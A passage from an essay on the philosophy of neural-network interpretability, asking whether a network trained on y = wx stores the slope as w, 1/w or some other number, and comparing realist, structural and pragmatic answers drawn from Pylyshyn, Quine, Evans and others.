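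Pylyshyn also asks how much of a theory's wording is supposed to correspond to something in the system. The laws of motion describe how planets move, but nobody thinks that the laws are represented inside a planet, or that it matters whether a physicist writes them in Newton's form or Hamilton's. A theory of grammar may make the stronger claim that each rule corresponds to something separate in the speaker's mind. Replacing 40 rules with 30 that allow the same sentences would then give a different theory. The strongest claim is that even the symbols within a rule correspond to distinct properties of the system.

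The equation y₂ = w·x₂ can likewise express three claims about a network. The first is only that the equation describes the network's predictions. The second is that the network also keeps the slope as a separate item, in some form. The third is that it keeps the slope as w and multiplies it by x₂. Under the third claim, y₂ = x₂ ÷ (1/w) is a different theory, because the network would keep 1/w and divide by it. Someone who reports that a network "computes y = wx" should therefore say which claim they mean.

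Something can shape a system's behaviour without being stored in the system. Pylyshyn's example is early vision, which works as though it assumed that light usually comes from above, although nobody thinks it uses a stored statement of that assumption. Similarly, a network trained on slopes between −0.75 and 0.75 may behave as though all slopes lie in that range without storing either limit.

### Danish schoolboys and a language of a hundred sentences

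The same problem had already come up in the philosophy of language. Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, imagines two grammars that allow exactly the same English sentences. Boys at one Danish school learn English from the first grammar, boys at another learn it from the second, and they all end up sounding alike. Both grammars *fit* the speech of all the boys, but each *guides* only half of them. For Quine, a rule guides people only if they know it and can state it.

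Noam Chomsky and his followers held that native speakers follow one particular grammar without being aware of it. Quine allowed that this might be true, but asked what would count as evidence for it. Suppose one grammar divides the sentence ABC into AB and C, and an equivalent grammar divides it into A and BC. Asking native speakers which division is correct would not help, because we do not yet know what the question means. Quine suggested looking for other dispositions in speakers, such as a readiness to transform sentences in some ways but not others.

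A network that adds the last three items of a sequence presents the same choice, since it could add either neighbouring pair first. No input-output test can reveal which pair it starts with, but an intervention might. How a network responds to a changed hidden state is a disposition of the kind Quine asked for, one that goes beyond its answers to ordinary inputs. Sutter and colleagues even created near equivalents of the Danish schoolboys by training some networks to hold one pair of intermediates and others to hold a rival pair. They could tell the two groups apart using swaps with simple maps.

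Gareth Evans proposed another kind of evidence in *Semantic theory and tacit knowledge* (1981). He considers a language with ten names and ten predicates, and therefore a hundred sentences. One theory of what its speakers know lists the meaning of each sentence separately. Another gives the meaning of each of the twenty words and a rule for combining them. Both theories assign the same meanings to all the sentences, but they suggest different patterns of learning and loss. If the second theory is right, speakers who have met "John" and "bald" in other sentences should understand "John is bald" the first time they hear it. If they forget what "John" means, they should no longer understand any of the ten sentences about John. Martin Davies later added evidence from how speakers revise their understanding.

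On this view, as Wright (1986) describes it in *Theory of Meaning a Philosophical Project*, a good theory has to reflect the causal structure of the states, presumably in the brain, that underlie the speakers' dispositions. So theories that agree about every sentence can still differ in how well they describe the speakers.

Evans's idea can distinguish w from x₂/x₁. Suppose one network stores w once and uses it for the rest of the series, while another computes a new ratio (x₂/x₁, x₃/x₁ and so on) as each new x arrives and multiplies it by y₁. Damaging the stored w should spoil every later prediction in the first network, whereas damaging x₂/x₁ should spoil only one prediction in the second. Seeing which predictions are spoiled does not distinguish w from 1/w, because the same predictions would depend on either one, but the size of the errors might, as in the example with rounding.

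### One device, two labels

The arguments so far compare different mechanisms, but philosophers of computation have also asked whether a single mechanism can have two correct descriptions. For example, a device might have two inputs and one output, each at either a high or a low voltage. The output is high only when both inputs are high.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high means 1 | If high means 0 |
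|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| High | Low | Low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| Low | High | Low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| Low | Low | Low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |

The device computes AND under one labelling and OR under the other. Both descriptions fit every voltage measurement, so measuring the voltages can't settle which function it computes. This is known as *computational indeterminacy*. Oron Shagrir has defended one answer, that the right description depends on what the voltages represent in the larger system. Méloux and colleagues avoided the problem in their counts by convention, always assigning 1 to the larger intervals of a unit's values and 0 to the smaller ones.

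Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, discusses a similar account of a device that adds, in which a state of the device carries information if some mapping assigns it a content. Egan thinks an explanation of the mind needs more than this, and she distinguishes mathematical content from cognitive content. The distinction is useful for a network trained on y = wx, where the same stored 3 might be a price per kilogram or a speed, depending on where the data came from. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, and experiments on the network alone would not reveal which it was.

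In the regression, the data determine how to read the inputs and outputs, so we can choose only how to label the intermediate value. We can call a stored number w and the next step multiplication by w, or we can call the same number a code for 1/w and the next step division by the quantity it encodes. For a single network, both descriptions state the same facts.

Suppose that when the slope rises from 3 to 4, the number stored in one network rises from 3 to 4, while the number stored in another falls from 1/3 to 1/4. Relabelling cannot remove this difference, because it doesn't change the numbers. A claim about form is therefore meaningful if it describes how a stored number varies with the slope, and not just what a researcher calls it.

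### A fact about the variable

A realist such as Pylyshyn holds that causal structure and format determine which variable a system stores. Pylyshyn credits Chomsky with bringing realism back into psychology. A network that holds 3 and multiplies is a different mechanism from one that holds 1/3 and divides. The two react differently to rounding and to changes in the stored number, and they may need different steps to use the slope in a new way. The case of the Danish schoolboys also supports realism, because the boys in the two schools learned different rules, and this would be true even if nobody could tell them apart by listening.

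The regression is a hard test for the realist because the network may store neither w nor 1/w. Suppose that all slopes are positive and the network stores w/(1 + w). A slope of 3 is then stored as 0.75, and the last step can compute 5 × 0.75/0.25 = 15. Putting 1/w into the formula instead of w gives 0.25, which is 1 − 0.75, so the stored number has the same relation to w as one minus that number has to 1/w. If the slopes lie between 1/3 and 3 and are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, a linear probe recovers w and 1/w from the stored number equally well, with an R² of 0.92 for each.

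A realist can still say exactly what number this network stores and how it changes with the slope. But there is no further fact about whether that number is "really" w or 1/w. Networks learn whatever numbers help them predict, and those numbers need not match any quantity with a short name.

Realists also have to ignore some differences. If we double a stored number and halve the weight that multiplies it, the network makes the same predictions, and hardly anyone would say that it now encodes a different variable. Pylyshyn thinks the choice between formulations of mechanics does not matter, because physicists make no claims about their notation. He would count a difference in form as real only where theorists make a claim about form.

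### What survives recoding

On the structural view, only what all the recodings share is real. Anderson comes close to this when he says that the distinction between two systems becomes "almost meaningless" if their operations match step by step. On this view, the numbers 3, 1/3 and 0.75 in the regression are three ways to store one variable, the slope. The ratio x₂/x₁ is a different variable, because series with the same slope can have different values of it.

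The theorems about a predictor's memory are a good argument for this view, since they determine which histories a recurrent network must distinguish but not which numbers it uses to distinguish them. Results that hold across networks also suggest that form is often incidental. Hu and colleagues cite work on sparse autoencoders, which split hidden states into simpler components. The individual components can change between training runs while the space they occupy together stays much the same. Hu and colleagues treat such results as a reason to reconsider the level at which to describe a mechanism, but they do not conclude that only the stable part is real.

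The weakness of the structural view is that we have to choose which recodings to allow. If each variable may only be recoded separately, w and x₂/x₁ remain distinct, but if we may recode the whole hidden state at once, the two methods count as the same, because a reversible map turns one into the other. If we also treated the hidden state as a recoding of the input, any network that kept its inputs distinct would have the same structure, trained or not. Sutter and colleagues' triviality theorem shows how serious this problem becomes in causal tests.

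A structuralist can avoid this by recoding only one variable at a time, but must then say where in the network one variable ends and another begins. That is a claim about causal structure, so the structuralist has to rely on part of the realist's view. Structuralists also dismiss differences that may matter later. For instance, a researcher needs to know the form in which a network encodes slopes to tell whether it can easily average them.

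### Prediction and control

A pragmatist asks only that an explanation predict what a system will do and, for some purposes, let us control it. Anderson favored this response to non-identifiability. He pointed out that no existing theory of imagery, whether based on pictures or propositions, came close to explaining all the data, and he thought building one that did would be worth more than winning the argument about format. An experiment could still refute such a theory, and would also refute every theory equivalent to it. Anderson even found equivalent theories reassuring, since a theory could be wrong about the brain's format and still be right in most other respects.

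Méloux and colleagues connect the pragmatic view with the philosophers Bas van Fraassen and Peter Achinstein. They also find it in Wu and colleagues' defence of distributed alignment search, which relied partly on the method's success at prediction and control. Méloux and colleagues compare rival explanations of a network with Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of mechanics, which start from different basic quantities and predict the same motions. Physicists can use whichever makes a problem easier.

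The pragmatic view works well for w and 1/w. To change a prediction from 15 to 20, we can set the slope to 4 or the reciprocal slope to 1/4, and with the right translation both interventions produce the same hidden state. Predictions alone would not distinguish w from x₂/x₁ either, but interventions do, because copying the stored value from another input has different effects in the two cases.

Even so, a pragmatist sometimes needs to know whether a network stores w or 1/w, because doubling a push has a different effect in each case. An engineer who has measured the effects of both the single and the double push doesn't need this knowledge for those two pushes. They do need it to predict the effect of a push they haven't tested.

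The pragmatic view also has trouble with interventions that work through a pathway the network does not normally use. Such an intervention gives the engineer control over the cases tested, so the explanation meets the pragmatist's standard, but control will fail on other inputs if the pathway behaves differently there. A pragmatist can guard against this only by testing more widely, while a realist would distrust the explanation from the start because it describes the wrong mechanism.
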